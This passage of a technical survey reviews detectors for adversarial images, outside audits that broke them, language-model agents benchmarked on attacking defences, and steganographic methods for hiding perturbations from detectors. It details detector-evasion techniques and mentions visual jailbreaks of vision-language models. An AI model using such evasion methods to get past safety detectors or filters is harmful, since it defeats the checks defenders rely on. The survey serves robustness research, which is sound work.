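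Gao and colleagues trained the detector on one attack at a time and tested it on five: FGSM, BIM, PGD, MIM (an iterative attack with momentum) and SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the classifier's outputs. They used ten ImageNet classes and 500 test photographs. After training on PGD, the detector caught at least 94% of the images from every attack. After training on MIM, it caught 73% of PGD images. After training on BIM, it caught only 64% to 70% of the images from each attack, including BIM itself. The low score on BIM images suggests that the training itself went badly, so the result doesn't show only a failure to generalise.

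The team then used PGD for all further training, so the results below come from training on an attack chosen for its performance on these same five attacks. The tables also report detection rates without false positive rates.

| Test (all detectors trained on PGD, ε = 8/255) | FGSM | MIM | PGD | SPSA | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both streams, attacks on VGG-16, ε = 8/255 | 99.8% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.4% | 94.4% |
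| Both streams, attacks on Inception V3, ε = 8/255 | 70.7% | 69.9% | 98.4% | 98.8% | 50.7% |
| Both streams, attacks on VGG-16, ε = 2/255 | 75.2% | 74.6% | 70.2% | 82.8% | 78.2% |
| Residuals only, attacks on VGG-16, ε = 2/255 | 80.0% | 80.8% | 88.8% | 83.2% | 88.0% |
| Colour only, attacks on VGG-16, ε = 2/255 | 31.6% | 26.6% | 31.0% | 60.6% | 21.2% |

The last three rows are good evidence for using residuals. When the attack was a quarter as strong as in training, the colour stream missed most of the images, but the residual stream still caught at least 80%. In this test, the two streams together did worse than the residual stream alone.

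The results for Inception V3, another image classifier, are less encouraging. The detector caught 98.4% of PGD images but only 50.7% of BIM images, although the two attacks differ only in PGD's random starting point. A likely explanation is that the detector learned to recognise noise that the random start leaves in the image. An attacker could avoid leaving this noise by omitting the random start. Gao and colleagues did not test any attack designed to evade their detector.

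### Hand-made features in 2025

*FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) returned to small sets of hand-made features. It computes 51 numbers per image and uses a small classifier to decide from them whether the image is adversarial. Of these numbers, 39 describe brightness gradients, the changes from one pixel to its neighbours. Another nine describe how much of the image consists of coarse or fine detail, and the remaining three measure edges, texture and the image's distance from a reference set of normal images. The features differ from SRM residuals but are meant to detect similar disturbances.

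When training and test attacks matched, the three classifiers were 97.8% to 99.9% accurate on FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial ImageNet pictures. Accuracy was lowest, between 86.2% and 89.8%, when the classifiers were trained on Carlini-Wagner and tested on DAmageNet. The AUC stayed at 98% or higher, so the features still separated adversarial images from clean ones, but the threshold learned from Carlini-Wagner was wrong for DAmageNet. A defender who has no examples of the new attack cannot know how to adjust the threshold.

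Yang and colleagues also prove that a linear classifier can separate an image from its adversarial version. However, they construct the classifier's weights from the difference between those two images. The proof therefore shows that each pair can be separated, as any two distinct points can, but not that one detector works for all images.

They also tested visual jailbreaks, which are images altered to make a vision-language model (one that answers questions about pictures) comply with harmful requests. The detector's accuracy was 86.8% for pixel changes of up to 16/255 and 98.2% for unlimited changes. The paper mentions both a training split of these images and a "pre-trained" detector, so it is unclear whether the detector had already been trained on such jailbreaks. The paper reports no detector-aware attack.

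### Compression, resizing and unfamiliar cameras

Researchers usually shrink ImageNet's JPEG photographs before attacking them. They add the perturbation last, so it reaches the detector unaltered. In practice, a website may compress or resize the picture after the attack.

JPEG divides an image into blocks of eight by eight pixels, describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, and rounds the amount of each pattern to a multiple of a step size. The finest patterns generally have the largest steps. If an attack adds 1 to some pixels of a flat grey block and subtracts 1 from the others in a chessboard pattern, the largest resulting amount is about 6.6, for the finest pattern. At a quality setting of 75, the standard step for that pattern is 50, so any amount below 25 becomes zero. The smaller amounts also round to zero, so the saved block is flat grey again.

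If compression removes the whole perturbation, the attack fails. The defender's problem is a perturbation that compression only smooths, so that it still fools the classifier but no longer has the fine zigzags the detector relies on.

Resizing also changes ordinary images. One way to double an image's width is to insert the average of each pair of neighbours between them, so 100 and 108 become 100, 104 and 108. Every inserted pixel has a residual of zero when predicted from its left and right neighbours. If a detector was trained on images without such pixels, the residual frequencies it learned would not match those of the resized image, even without an attack. Sharpening and sensor noise, by contrast, make neighbours differ more, which could cause false alarms. Steganalysts face the same problem when looking for hidden messages and call it cover-source mismatch.

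Researchers have mostly not measured how much compression, resizing or a different source of photographs weakens detection. Neither Bonnet and colleagues nor Gao and colleagues compressed the attacked images, resized them afterwards or tested photographs from a separate source. Gao and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their detector accepts only one image size, so a defender would have to resize most pictures before using it.

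Some measurements exist for adversarial patches, which are conspicuous patterns covering part of an image rather than faint changes across it. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), adding noise to ImageNet pictures reduced one patch detector's accuracy from 97.9% to 94.9%. When the detector had also not been trained on that kind of patch, noise reduced its accuracy by 5% to 6%. Noise should hide a faint perturbation more easily than a patch, so these results are weak evidence of how well pixel statistics would reveal faint perturbations in noisy images.

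### Damaged digits

Qin and colleagues tested their capsule detector on Corrupted MNIST, whose digits have 17 kinds of damage, none designed by an attacker, and are still readable to people. The first number in each cell is the percentage of digits that the network mislabelled, and the second is the percentage that the network mislabelled and the detector accepted.

| Damage | CapsNet | CNN+CR | CNN+R |
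|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 / 0.2 | 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.6 / 0.4 |
| JPEG compression | 0.8 / 0.4 | 0.8 / 0.5 | 0.7 / 0.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 12.1 / 0.0 | 9.8 / 0.0 | 6.7 / 0.0 |
| Gaussian blur | 10.3 / 4.1 | 6.7 / 4.2 | 8.9 / 6.4 |
| Rotation | 6.5 / 2.2 | 6.1 / 1.6 | 6.5 / 3.4 |
| Fog | 83.7 / 0.0 | 66.0 / 0.5 | 65.6 / 0.1 |
| Changed contrast | 92.0 / 0.0 | 72.0 / 32.6 | 73.4 / 49.4 |

The capsule network was less accurate than the other two on digits with fog or changed contrast, but its detector rejected every one it misclassified. The detector did worst on blurred digits, accepting about 40% of those the network misclassified. A decoder that reconstructs digits from only 16 numbers tends to produce smooth images, so a blurred input may match its reconstruction fairly closely.

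Rejecting a foggy digit that the network would misread is useful to someone who only wants to avoid wrong labels, but it is a false alarm for someone looking for attackers. The table also omits how many damaged digits the detector rejected even though the network had read them correctly. The JPEG result shows that compression barely affects how the network reads clean digits, but not whether it would help an attack evade detection.

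Qin and colleagues doubted that the method would carry over to ImageNet, because L2 distance is a poor measure of whether two photographs show the same thing and one class's capsule cannot describe a whole scene. They suggested looking for a better measure of similarity. Changing the measure would mean retraining the decoder and resetting the threshold, since the method uses the same distance to train the decoder and to score the image.

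### Reconstruction without capsules

*MirrorCheck* (2024) describes a detector for vision-language models that avoids both problems. The model writes a caption for the image, and a text-to-image generator draws a new picture from that caption. If an attack makes the model describe a cat as a bus, the new picture should show a bus. Image encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a vector describing its content, then process both pictures. The detector rejects the input if the two vectors are not similar enough.

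This detector works like the capsule-reconstruction detectors, but it reconstructs the image from a caption instead of a capsule. A caption can mention the background, and comparing vectors tolerates more differences than comparing pixels. The detector uses several encoders in case the attacker used one of them to create the adversarial image. Its threshold depends on the chosen generator and encoders, so the paper recommends recalibrating it for each combination.

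*Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (2026) describes a newer reconstruction detector for networks that send intermediate results from one device to another. The detector reconstructs those results instead of the image, but harmless noise in the connection can still resemble an attack and cause many false alarms. The paper therefore adds the median absolute deviation, a measure of the spread of reconstruction errors that one large spike hardly affects. For errors of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 9, the median is 2 and the distances from it are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 7, whose median is 1.

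Researchers have tested reconstruction against attackers who know about the detector in a related task, recognising AI-generated images. These detectors rely on the fact that certain networks reproduce generated images more accurately than real photographs. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) used invisible perturbations to increase the reconstruction error, so that the detectors classified generated images as real. The attacks worked on three detectors and still weakened them considerably after the images were realistically degraded. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) reports that similar attacks reduced detectors to nearly random accuracy, and that adversarial training did not prevent this.

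These results suggest that capsule detectors may also be vulnerable, but do not prove it. Evading a capsule detector is probably harder, because the attacker has to change the label while keeping the reconstruction good, whereas an attacker hiding a generated image has to make the reconstruction worse.

### Detectors built on CLIP

Two detectors from 2026 rely on the model CLIP rather than on residuals or reconstruction. CLIP converts images and text into vectors, which can be compared to measure how well a phrase fits a picture.

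In *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026) compare each image with ten phrases such as "An image with noise" and "An image with corrupted pixels". They use 200 clean images to measure how the ten similarities normally vary, then combine the similarities into one score along the direction of greatest variation. The detector never trains on attacked images, but the researchers used some to choose how to combine the similarities, so the method isn't entirely independent of known attacks. The wording also matters, since "A noisy image" was useless.

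The table gives the AUC for attacks on Wide ResNet, one of the four classifiers in the test. The wavelet method, included for comparison, estimates how much noise an image contains. It is a simple technique related to the steganalysis detectors.

| Detector | FGSM | PGD | BIM | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with ten phrases | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.4% | 78.0% | 77.6% |
| Wavelet noise estimate | 99.6% | 97.4% | 82.9% | 50.5% | 50.1% |

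Measuring noise is almost enough to detect FGSM and PGD, but is no better than guessing against Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool. Krakover and colleagues found that perturbations from the latter two attacks tend to follow the edges in the picture, where pixels are hardest to predict from their neighbours, whereas those from the other attacks look more like random noise. SRNet's 94.5% against Carlini-Wagner shows that the attack still leaves a trace, but finding it takes more than estimating the noise level. Krakover and colleagues report no detector-aware attack and name changes in image type as an open problem.

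Vashagh and Razavi-Far compared each image with 70 general phrases about animals, vehicles, food and other subjects. They calculated 43 features from the similarities, including how much these change when the image is slightly shifted or blurred. They trained the detector on PGD attacks and tested it on four others, one of which warps the image instead of adding noise to it. Across three image collections and three CLIP-style models, the AUC ranged from 90.1% to 99.8%.

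A detector with an AUC at the lower end of that range can still miss many attacks. In another of their experiments, a simplified version of the detector had an AUC of 94.7% but caught only 74.1% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%. The full version, with an AUC of 98.7%, caught 92.9% at the same rate.

*VALD* (2026) also uses slightly altered copies of the image, checking whether a vision-language model responds to them consistently. The method can fail when the model makes the same mistake on every copy, as happened with a very noisy picture of two motorcycles.

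Vashagh and Razavi-Far then tested attacks that took their detector into account. Across three types of attack, the detector's average AUC fell from above 98% when the attacks ignored it to 79.3% on CIFAR-10 and 83.8% on STL-10, another collection of small photographs. Four older methods, which measure how far an image's vector lies from those of ordinary images, did worse against detector-aware attacks, with average AUCs between 64.8% and 75.2%. The paper describes these attacks only briefly, so a better-tuned one might lower all of the figures further.

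## Audits of published detectors by outside researchers

Researchers who test their own detector also have to design the attacks on it, and once an attack fails they have little reason to look for a better one. In an audit, other researchers design an attack specifically for the finished detector. The attacks in two large audits, in 2017 and 2020, defeated or weakened every detector covered.

### Ten detectors from seven papers

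Carlini and Wagner's 2017 survey examined ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose any. All ten are older than the steganalysis and capsule-reconstruction detectors. Three use a second neural network to recognise adversarial images, three use principal component analysis, two use other statistical tests, one blurs the image, and one randomly switches off parts of the classifier. Seven of the detectors came without source code, so Carlini and Wagner rebuilt them.

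The auditors first ran the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack without tailoring it to any detector. Even so, six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their designers had believed. One, a network that takes the classifier's inner layers as input, had caught 99% of simple attacks such as FGSM, but it caught only 81% of Carlini-Wagner images and wrongly rejected 28% of ordinary ones. Another detector applies a series of tests and rejects an image that fails any of them. It would have had to reject 92% of ordinary MNIST digits to be of any use against Carlini-Wagner.

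The auditors then designed a white-box attack for each detector that had withstood the earlier tests. The table gives the average L2 size of the perturbations that fooled only the classifier and of those that also evaded the detector.

| Detector | Images | Unaware attacks caught | L2 size, classifier alone | L2 size, classifier and detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | MNIST | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
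| Separate detector network | MNIST | 98% | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Network reading the inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81% | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Kernel density (unusual inner activity) | MNIST | no figure | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Random switching-off (dropout) | MNIST | 75% | 2.05 | 3.68 |

On MNIST, the first two detectors caught nearly every attack by attackers who didn't know about them, but attackers who did know needed perturbations only 10% to 13% larger to evade them. On CIFAR-10, the increase was less than 5%. Only the last two detectors forced attackers to make changes large enough for people to begin noticing.

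Attackers did not need the detector's parameters either. When the auditors trained their own copy of the first detector on separate data and attacked the copy, 98% of the images also fooled the original. The same method succeeded 98% of the time against a classifier with no detector, with perturbations only 4% smaller.

### Fooling the classifier and the detector together

An attacker can include a detector in the Carlini-Wagner attack by adding the detector's suspicion score to the penalty for missing the target class. But if that score varies over several orders of magnitude during the search, no single value of the balancing constant c works throughout, and the attack fails for reasons unrelated to the detector's strength.

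For the separate detector network, Carlini and Wagner merged the two models into one classifier with an extra class. Let Z(x)ᵢ be the classifier's score for class i, out of N classes, and let D(x) be the detector's score, which is positive when it rejects the image. The merged scores are

G(x)ᵢ = Z(x)ᵢ for i ≤ N, and G(x)ₙ₊₁ = (D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z(x)ⱼ for the extra class, N + 1.

Suppose the classifier's highest score is 8. If D(x) = 0.5, the extra class scores 12, so the merged model G labels the image "adversarial". If D(x) = −0.5, the extra class scores 4 and G keeps the classifier's label. An attacker can therefore run the ordinary attack on G, because any image that G assigns to the target class has fooled the classifier and passed the detector. This attack succeeded every time.

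The kernel density detector compares the activity in the classifier's last hidden layer with the activity that training images of the same class produce, and rejects an image whose activity is unusual. To evade it, the auditors first made an image that fooled the classifier, then kept adjusting it with a different penalty, which drops to zero once the image is more typical than half of the training images. On CIFAR-10 they did not need the second step, because in 80% of cases the adversarial image was already more typical of its new class than the original was of its own.

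The dropout detector runs the classifier many times with different units switched off and rejects an image if the outputs vary too much. The merged model worked badly against it, and the detector still caught 60% of the attacks. The auditors then dropped the detector's score, fixed several random versions of the network, and searched for an image that all of them would assign to the target class, since the outputs hardly vary when every version agrees. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 it needed perturbations about five times the usual size, though they were still invisible. The auditors considered the dropout detector the only one of the ten they had not completely broken.

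### "No known intrinsic properties"

Several of the ten detectors relied on the claim that adversarial images differ inherently from natural ones. Carlini and Wagner concluded that there were "no known intrinsic properties" separating the two. The differences the designers had measured came from particular attacks or, like the black borders of MNIST, from particular datasets. The conclusion covers only known properties, so it leaves open whether someone could find one that every attack must disturb.

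The auditors also thought detectors that work directly on pixel values were too simple to succeed. That judgement does not necessarily apply to steganalysis, which uses statistics computed from the pixels.

They advised designers of later detectors to:

- test against strong iterative attacks;
- build a differentiable function that is lowest when the image fools both classifier and detector, and show that an attack minimising it fails;
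- use more than MNIST;
- release their source code, since other researchers otherwise have to guess at details.

### Obfuscated gradients

Adversarial images existed for the dropout detector, but the first attack failed to find them because the gradient did not lead to them. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner called this general problem obfuscated gradients. A defence can cause it deliberately or by accident, and its designers may then wrongly conclude that the defence is robust because an attack failed.

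Rounding is one simple obstacle to gradient attacks, including those on steganalysis detectors. If a detector rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 10, changing a pixel from 102 to 103 has no effect, so the gradient is zero, but changing it to 106 makes it round to 110 and might alter the decision. Randomness is a different obstacle, because the gradient points in a new direction each time the attacker computes it.

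Attackers can work around both rounding and randomness. They can compute the score with rounding applied but calculate the gradient as if rounding had left each pixel unchanged. This technique, called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), works only if the substitute used for the gradient behaves much like the real step. To handle randomness, they average the gradient over many random draws. They can also estimate a useful direction for changing the image without the model's gradient, using the scores the model returns for many slightly different images.

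### A statistical test based on noise

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann proposed a detector in 2019 that adds random noise to an image and measures how the classifier's scores change. If y is the predicted class and i another class, let the lead be the score for y minus the score for i. The test computes

dᵢ(x) = lead on x − average lead on x with noise,

and rejects the image if this drop is too large for any class i. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, worked out why the standard attacks fail this test. The numbers below are invented to illustrate their explanation.

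| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| PGD | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.1 | −3 | 3.1 |
| Scores copied from an ordinary image | 6 | 5 | 1 |

The PGD image's predicted class has an abnormally large lead over the other classes, so noise can shrink that lead a lot. The Carlini-Wagner image is so close to the decision boundary that noise easily pushes it back across. An attacker therefore needs an image about as far from the boundary as an ordinary one.

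The auditors picked an ordinary image from another class and altered the attacked image until the classifier gave both nearly the same score for each class. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, all of the altered images fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of them. Its designers had reported a detection rate of 71.4% in that setting. When the auditors also matched the scores under added noise, the detector caught none. Because it rejects some ordinary images, it was less likely to reject these attacked images than ordinary ones. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran had independently presented a very similar attack in 2019.

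### Detectors whose designers had tried to break them

By 2020 most designers were following the advice to test their defences against attackers who know about them. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences and found stronger attacks on every one, though nearly all had been tested this way. Five of the thirteen included a detector, among them Roth and colleagues'. The designers' own tests of the other four detectors fell short in different ways.

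The detector by Hu and colleagues accepts an image only if its label survives added noise and an attack can change that label within a few steps. The first condition rejects images too close to a decision boundary, and the second rejects those too far from one. To test the detector, its designers used a loss with four terms, which is hard to minimise, and a version of PGD that omitted the usual sign operation. Without that operation, each step is proportional to the gradient, which can be as small as 0.00001 when the classifier is confident. Outside researchers used a much simpler method. They made an adversarial image that the classifier labelled with high confidence, then blended it with the original in different proportions until the mixture met both conditions. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0%, and the detector flagged none of the adversarial images.

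Yin and colleagues trained one detector for each class to reject altered images from other classes. The auditors wrote that the designers "seemed to have done everything right", and at first expected the detector to withstand their attack. The flaw was in one line of the designers' own attack, which raised the score of whichever wrong class's detector was highest. The system uses only the detector for the class the classifier has chosen, so part of the perturbation was wasted. The auditors instead aimed at each wrong class in turn, which cut the system's accuracy under attack from 30% to 11% at a false positive rate of 5%. For a second version, which labels the image by comparing all the detectors' scores, accuracy fell from 55% to 37%. Doubling the number of steps and restarting the attack ten times lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point, so this defence kept some of its robustness.

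Li, Bradshaw and Sharma's system is closer to the capsule detectors because it reconstructs its input separately for each class. It combines the reconstruction error with three other quantities to choose a label, and a detector then rejects unusual sets of class probabilities. Tramèr and colleagues found that the reconstruction error hardly differed between classes and that one of the other quantities almost entirely determined the label. They attacked only that quantity, which reduced accuracy to below 5%, and the detector caught only 20% of the attacks on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 they then altered images to match the internal features of an ordinary image from another class, and every attack fooled both the classifier and the detector. A defence can evidently compute a reconstruction without relying on it, so it is worth checking how much the reconstruction affects the decision.

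The last detector protects speech recognition by comparing the transcript of the first part of a recording with the beginning of the full transcript. Its designers' attack sometimes failed even with no limit on the perturbation. An attacker with no limit can drown out the original recording, so the designers should have realized that their attack was faulty. The auditors' attack succeeded every time. The largest change they needed to make to a recording had a median of 46, on a scale of 65,536 values, compared with 41 for a system with no detector.

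None of these attacks required a new technique. Tramèr and colleagues blamed the designers' method, particularly their habit of reusing an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without rethinking it for the new one. They pointed out that for any given attack, somebody can build a weak defence that stops it. Before publishing, they contacted all thirteen design teams, and twelve confirmed the results.

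### What a successful attack proves

A successful attack refutes the claim that a particular detector withstands a particular kind of attacker within a particular bound, but it does not show that the idea behind the detector is worthless. Tramèr and colleagues say that some versions of the techniques they examined may improve robustness, and the fact that Yin and colleagues' detector partly withstood attack supports this.

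After so many published detectors have failed, a new detector's good results in its designers' own tests deserve less trust. But these failures don't prove that all detectors must fail. The auditors chose their cases from published work, and a detector built on another principle might do better. Proving a general limit would require a mathematical argument, such as the one Tramèr later made by comparing detection with classification.

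An unsuccessful audit may mean that the detector is robust or that the auditors chose the wrong loss, as they initially did with dropout.

### Training the detector on attacks against it

One reply to the audits is to train detectors on the attacks that beat them. Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, call their version RADAR. It leaves the classifier f unchanged and trains the detector g to minimise the average of

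max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of [classifier's loss on x + δ + detector's loss on x + δ].

The attacker looks for the perturbation δ that makes both models most wrong, and the detector is then trained on equal numbers of attacked and ordinary images. A step that fools one model can undo progress against the other, so the attacker uses Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent, which removes the conflicting part of each step.

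Lapid and colleagues tested six detector networks on CIFAR-10, SVHN and 50 ImageNet classes, with ε = 16/255. Before adversarial training, the detectors had an AUC of 1.00 against ordinary PGD. Against attacks designed to evade the detector as well, the AUC was close to zero on SVHN and ImageNet, meaning that the detectors almost always gave attacked images lower suspicion scores than ordinary ones. At a 5% false-positive rate, the average undetected rate was between 84% and 99%, depending on the dataset and the attack, and it fell to between 0% and 2% after adversarial training. The retrained detectors also worked well on images made to fool a classifier other than the one used in their training.

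This is a large improvement, but the tests used the training attack and a close variant of it. The results at other bounds also suggest that the attack was not finding the images most likely to evade detection. At some smaller values of ε, up to 17% of attacks evaded detection, compared with at most 5% for the same attack at 16/255. Every perturbation allowed under a smaller bound is also allowed under a larger one, so a thorough attacker should succeed at least as often at 16/255.

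Lapid and colleagues observed that the attacker's loss stopped falling after a few steps and took this as a sign of robustness, but a detector with obfuscated gradients would produce the same pattern. An auditor could distinguish the two by starting the attack from images that passed at a smaller ε, or by using a gradient-free attack. The audit of Yin and colleagues' detectors, which were also trained on attacks, suggests that only part of the gain would survive.

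### Combining detectors

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Attack as Defense*, observed that most adversarial images lie close to the classifier's decision boundary, so a second attack can easily change their label again. Their detector attacks every incoming image and counts the steps needed to change its label. With BIM as the second attack, it needed an average of 16 queries to the classifier for an adversarial MNIST digit and 148 for an ordinary one. On ImageNet the averages were 1 and 4. The detector caught 95.2% of the adversarial ImageNet images but wrongly rejected about 10% of the ordinary ones.

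An attacker who knows about the detector can push the image further past the decision boundary, which usually takes a larger perturbation. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a second detector for large perturbations and trained the classifier on adversarial images. They report that the combination cut the success rate of such attackers from 72% to 0% on CIFAR-10 and from 100% to 0% on MNIST. These figures come from the designers' own attacks, and the classifier's training accounts for part of the drop on CIFAR-10.

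Combining detectors helps only if few images within the attacker's bound can pass all of them at once, and earlier audits suggest that this can't be assumed. Hu and colleagues' detector required images to be neither too near a decision boundary nor too far from one, and blending two images was enough to meet both requirements. Roth and colleagues offered a version of their test with ten sources of noise instead of one, but it caught 10% of images from the first score-copying attack, down from 17%. They had to loosen all the thresholds to keep the false positive rate the same.

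### Audits by language-model agents

An audit takes expert time, and most published defences never get one. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues argued that audits could not be automated, because each defence needs its own attack. AutoAttack, the best automatic tool at the time, only partly succeeded against two defences that Tramèr's team had broken completely, and it could not be applied directly to detectors.

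*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents built on language models can write and run code that defeats published defences. It includes 51 implementations of these defences, some of them detectors, and another 24 that experts had rewritten as teaching exercises. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to alter the images within a fixed bound. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy falls below half of its usual value.

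The researchers divided the task into four steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on the published defences in this first round, got 31 of the 51 defences to run in the required form and obtained usable gradients for 22. It made a working FGSM attack on 13 and a successful iterative attack on 11. Most of its failures therefore came before the attack steps. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, because they kept calling functions that this version lacks. Whether a defence survives such an audit may therefore depend more on its code than on its robustness.

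For the version published later in 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) added newer models. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defences, compared with 13% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the two did about equally well on the exercises. Together, all the agents broke 37% of the published defences and 87% of the exercises. The researchers do not report separate results for detectors, and they warn against treating a success as a definitive break, because they may have simplified a defence or chosen poor settings for it.

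These scores are also out of date, because models have become much better at programming. By 2026 a coding agent that repeatedly revised existing attacks on language models had produced new ones that outperformed more than 30 published methods. In the first round, an attempt to break one image defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, so designers can now afford to have an agent attack a detector before they publish it.

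## Attacks designed against steganalysis detectors

Liu and colleagues believed that their detector would escape what they call secondary attacks, which had fooled both earlier detectors and their classifiers. In their 2018 preprint, they wrote that such attacks "cannot be directly performed" on their method, because it uses hand-made features and an ensemble of linear discriminants instead of a neural network. In the 2019 published version, they wrote only that the attacks are "hard to be directly performed".

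The preprint reports no attempt at a secondary attack and leaves designing one as an open problem. Its argument depends on two doubtful assumptions: that an attacker needs the gradient of the detector's suspicion score, and that rounding, counting and voting make that gradient unavailable. An attacker who knows which pixel changes are hard to detect can favour them without using the detector. An attacker who does want a gradient can replace the counts with a smooth approximation, or change pixels one at a time and measure how the score changes. Researchers have used all three methods successfully.

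### Hiding a perturbation like a message

Bonnet and colleagues built an attack using steganographic methods for changing pixels without being noticed. They began with an image altered by PGD, whose pixels have fractional values. An attacker has to convert these to whole numbers to save the image, so the team used that step to hide the perturbation. For each colour value, they chose the whole-number change that kept the wrong label at the lowest steganographic cost.

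A steganographic cost w(ℓ) estimates how conspicuous changing a value by ℓ would be. The attacker computes the costs from the original image, which the detector does not have. Bonnet and colleagues compared three ways of setting the costs.

HILL gives a low cost to changes in busy areas. It first applies this filter to the image:

| | left | centre | right |
|---|---|---|---|
| above | −1 | 2 | −1 |
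| level | 2 | −4 | 2 |
| below | −1 | 2 | −1 |

The result is four times the residual in Schöttle and colleagues' detector, with the sign reversed, so the attacker and the defender use the same measure of how predictable a pixel is. HILL averages the absolute values of the results over three-by-three squares, takes the reciprocal, and averages again over 15-by-15 squares. Before the second averaging, an average of 2 in a smooth area gives a cost of 0.5, and an average of 40 in a busy one gives 0.025.

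MiPOD derives its costs from a statistical model. It treats the residual at pixel i as random noise with a mean of zero and a variance of σᵢ². Changing the pixel by ℓ shifts the mean to ℓ, and the cost measures how easily someone could tell the two distributions apart:

wᵢ(ℓ) = ℓ²/σᵢ².

A change of 1 costs 4 where the variance is 0.25, but only 0.04 where it is 25. Doubling a change quadruples its cost.

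HILL and MiPOD add up the costs of individual changes as if neighbouring changes did not affect each other. GINA does not make this assumption. It divides each of the three colour channels into four interleaved grids and processes the 12 grids one after another, beginning with green. After changing some pixels, it reduces the cost of changing a neighbouring value in the same direction to one ninth. The values of neighbouring pixels, and the three colour values of a single pixel, therefore tend to rise or fall together.

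This matters because steganalysis detectors measure differences between neighbours. In the earlier example, an attack that alternately added and subtracted 1 turned the smooth ramp 100, 101, 102, 103, 104 into a zigzag. If the attack instead adds 1 to all five pixels, they become 101, 102, 103, 104, 105. Every difference is still −1, so SPAM's counts for the ramp don't change. The attack leaves a trace only where a group of pixels that changed together meets pixels that did not.

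### Choosing the change for each pixel

The attacker's problem is to find whole-number changes ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ that

minimise Σ wᵢ(ℓᵢ), while the classifier still gives the wrong label.

A 224 by 224 colour photograph has 150,528 values, so even with two options for each there are 2 to the power of 150,528 combinations. Bonnet and colleagues made the problem manageable by assuming that, for images close to the attacked one, the classifier's output responds linearly to each change. The attacker can then treat every value separately and choose the ℓᵢ that minimises

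wᵢ(ℓᵢ) − λgᵢℓᵢ.

Here gᵢ is the amount by which raising value i by 1 increases the wrong label's lead over the correct one, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives the label relative to the risk of detection. With MiPOD's costs, the best change before rounding is λgᵢσᵢ²/2. This change is large where it strongly affects the classifier and the surrounding image is noisy.

The attacker then takes the nearest value from a short list centred on pᵢ, the original attack's change. A two-value list contains the whole numbers just below and above pᵢ, and a four-value list adds the next whole number in each direction.

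Suppose PGD has raised two pixels by 0.6 each, one in a smooth area with a variance of 1 and one in a textured area with a variance of 8. Let λgᵢ be 0.5 for both. The table shows the quantity to be minimised for each possible change.

| Change ℓ | Allowed with | Smooth pixel: ℓ² − 0.5ℓ | Textured pixel: ℓ²/8 − 0.5ℓ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | four values | 1.5 | 0.625 |
| 0 | two or four values | 0 | 0 |
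| 1 | two or four values | 0.5 | −0.375 |
| 2 | four values | 3 | −0.5 |

The attacker leaves the smooth pixel unchanged and raises the textured one by 1 when two values are allowed, or by 2 when four are allowed.

Ordinary rounding would raise both pixels by 1. Raising only the textured pixel by 2 has the same effect on the label, since the two pixels influence the classifier equally. This reduces the steganographic cost from 1 + 1/8 = 1.125 to 4/8 = 0.5, making the perturbation less conspicuous, but increases its L2 size from √2, or about 1.41, to 2.

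Four values also let the attacker undo more of the original attack. If PGD had raised the smooth pixel by 1.6, the two-value list would contain only 1 and 2, and he would have to leave the pixel altered. The four-value list runs from 0 to 3, so he could restore the pixel's original value.

When a pixel's neighbours have already changed, GINA divides the cost of changing it in the same direction by nine, which makes the best change in that direction nine times as large. For the smooth pixel, the best change before rounding rises from 0.25 to 2.25, so the attacker would raise the pixel by 1 with two allowed values, or by 2 with four. GINA can therefore spread a perturbation into smooth areas that MiPOD would avoid, as long as whole groups of pixels change in the same direction.

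Because the classifier is not linear, Bonnet and colleagues checked each candidate image by running the classifier on it. If the label was still wrong, they lowered λ to make the image less conspicuous; otherwise they raised it, repeating the process until λ settled. The method never used the detector's parameters, its gradient or even its output for an image.

### How much detection suffers

The team applied these methods to PGD attacks on EfficientNet-b0 and tested the resulting images on the detectors it had trained on FGSM images. The baseline in the first row keeps the perturbation's L2 norm small when rounding but ignores steganographic costs. Detection rates are for a 5% false positive rate. The last column is the attack's success rate multiplied by the share of attacked images that SRNet missed.

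| Method | Allowed values | L2 size | SCRMQ1 detects | SRNet detects | Chance of fooling classifier and SRNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 84 | 81.2% | 93.3% | 5.9% |
| HILL | 2 | 93 | 74.8% | 86.1% | 12.2% |
| HILL | 4 | 105 | 72.4% | 85.5% | 12.9% |
| MiPOD | 2 | 100 | 74.9% | 84.0% | 14.1% |
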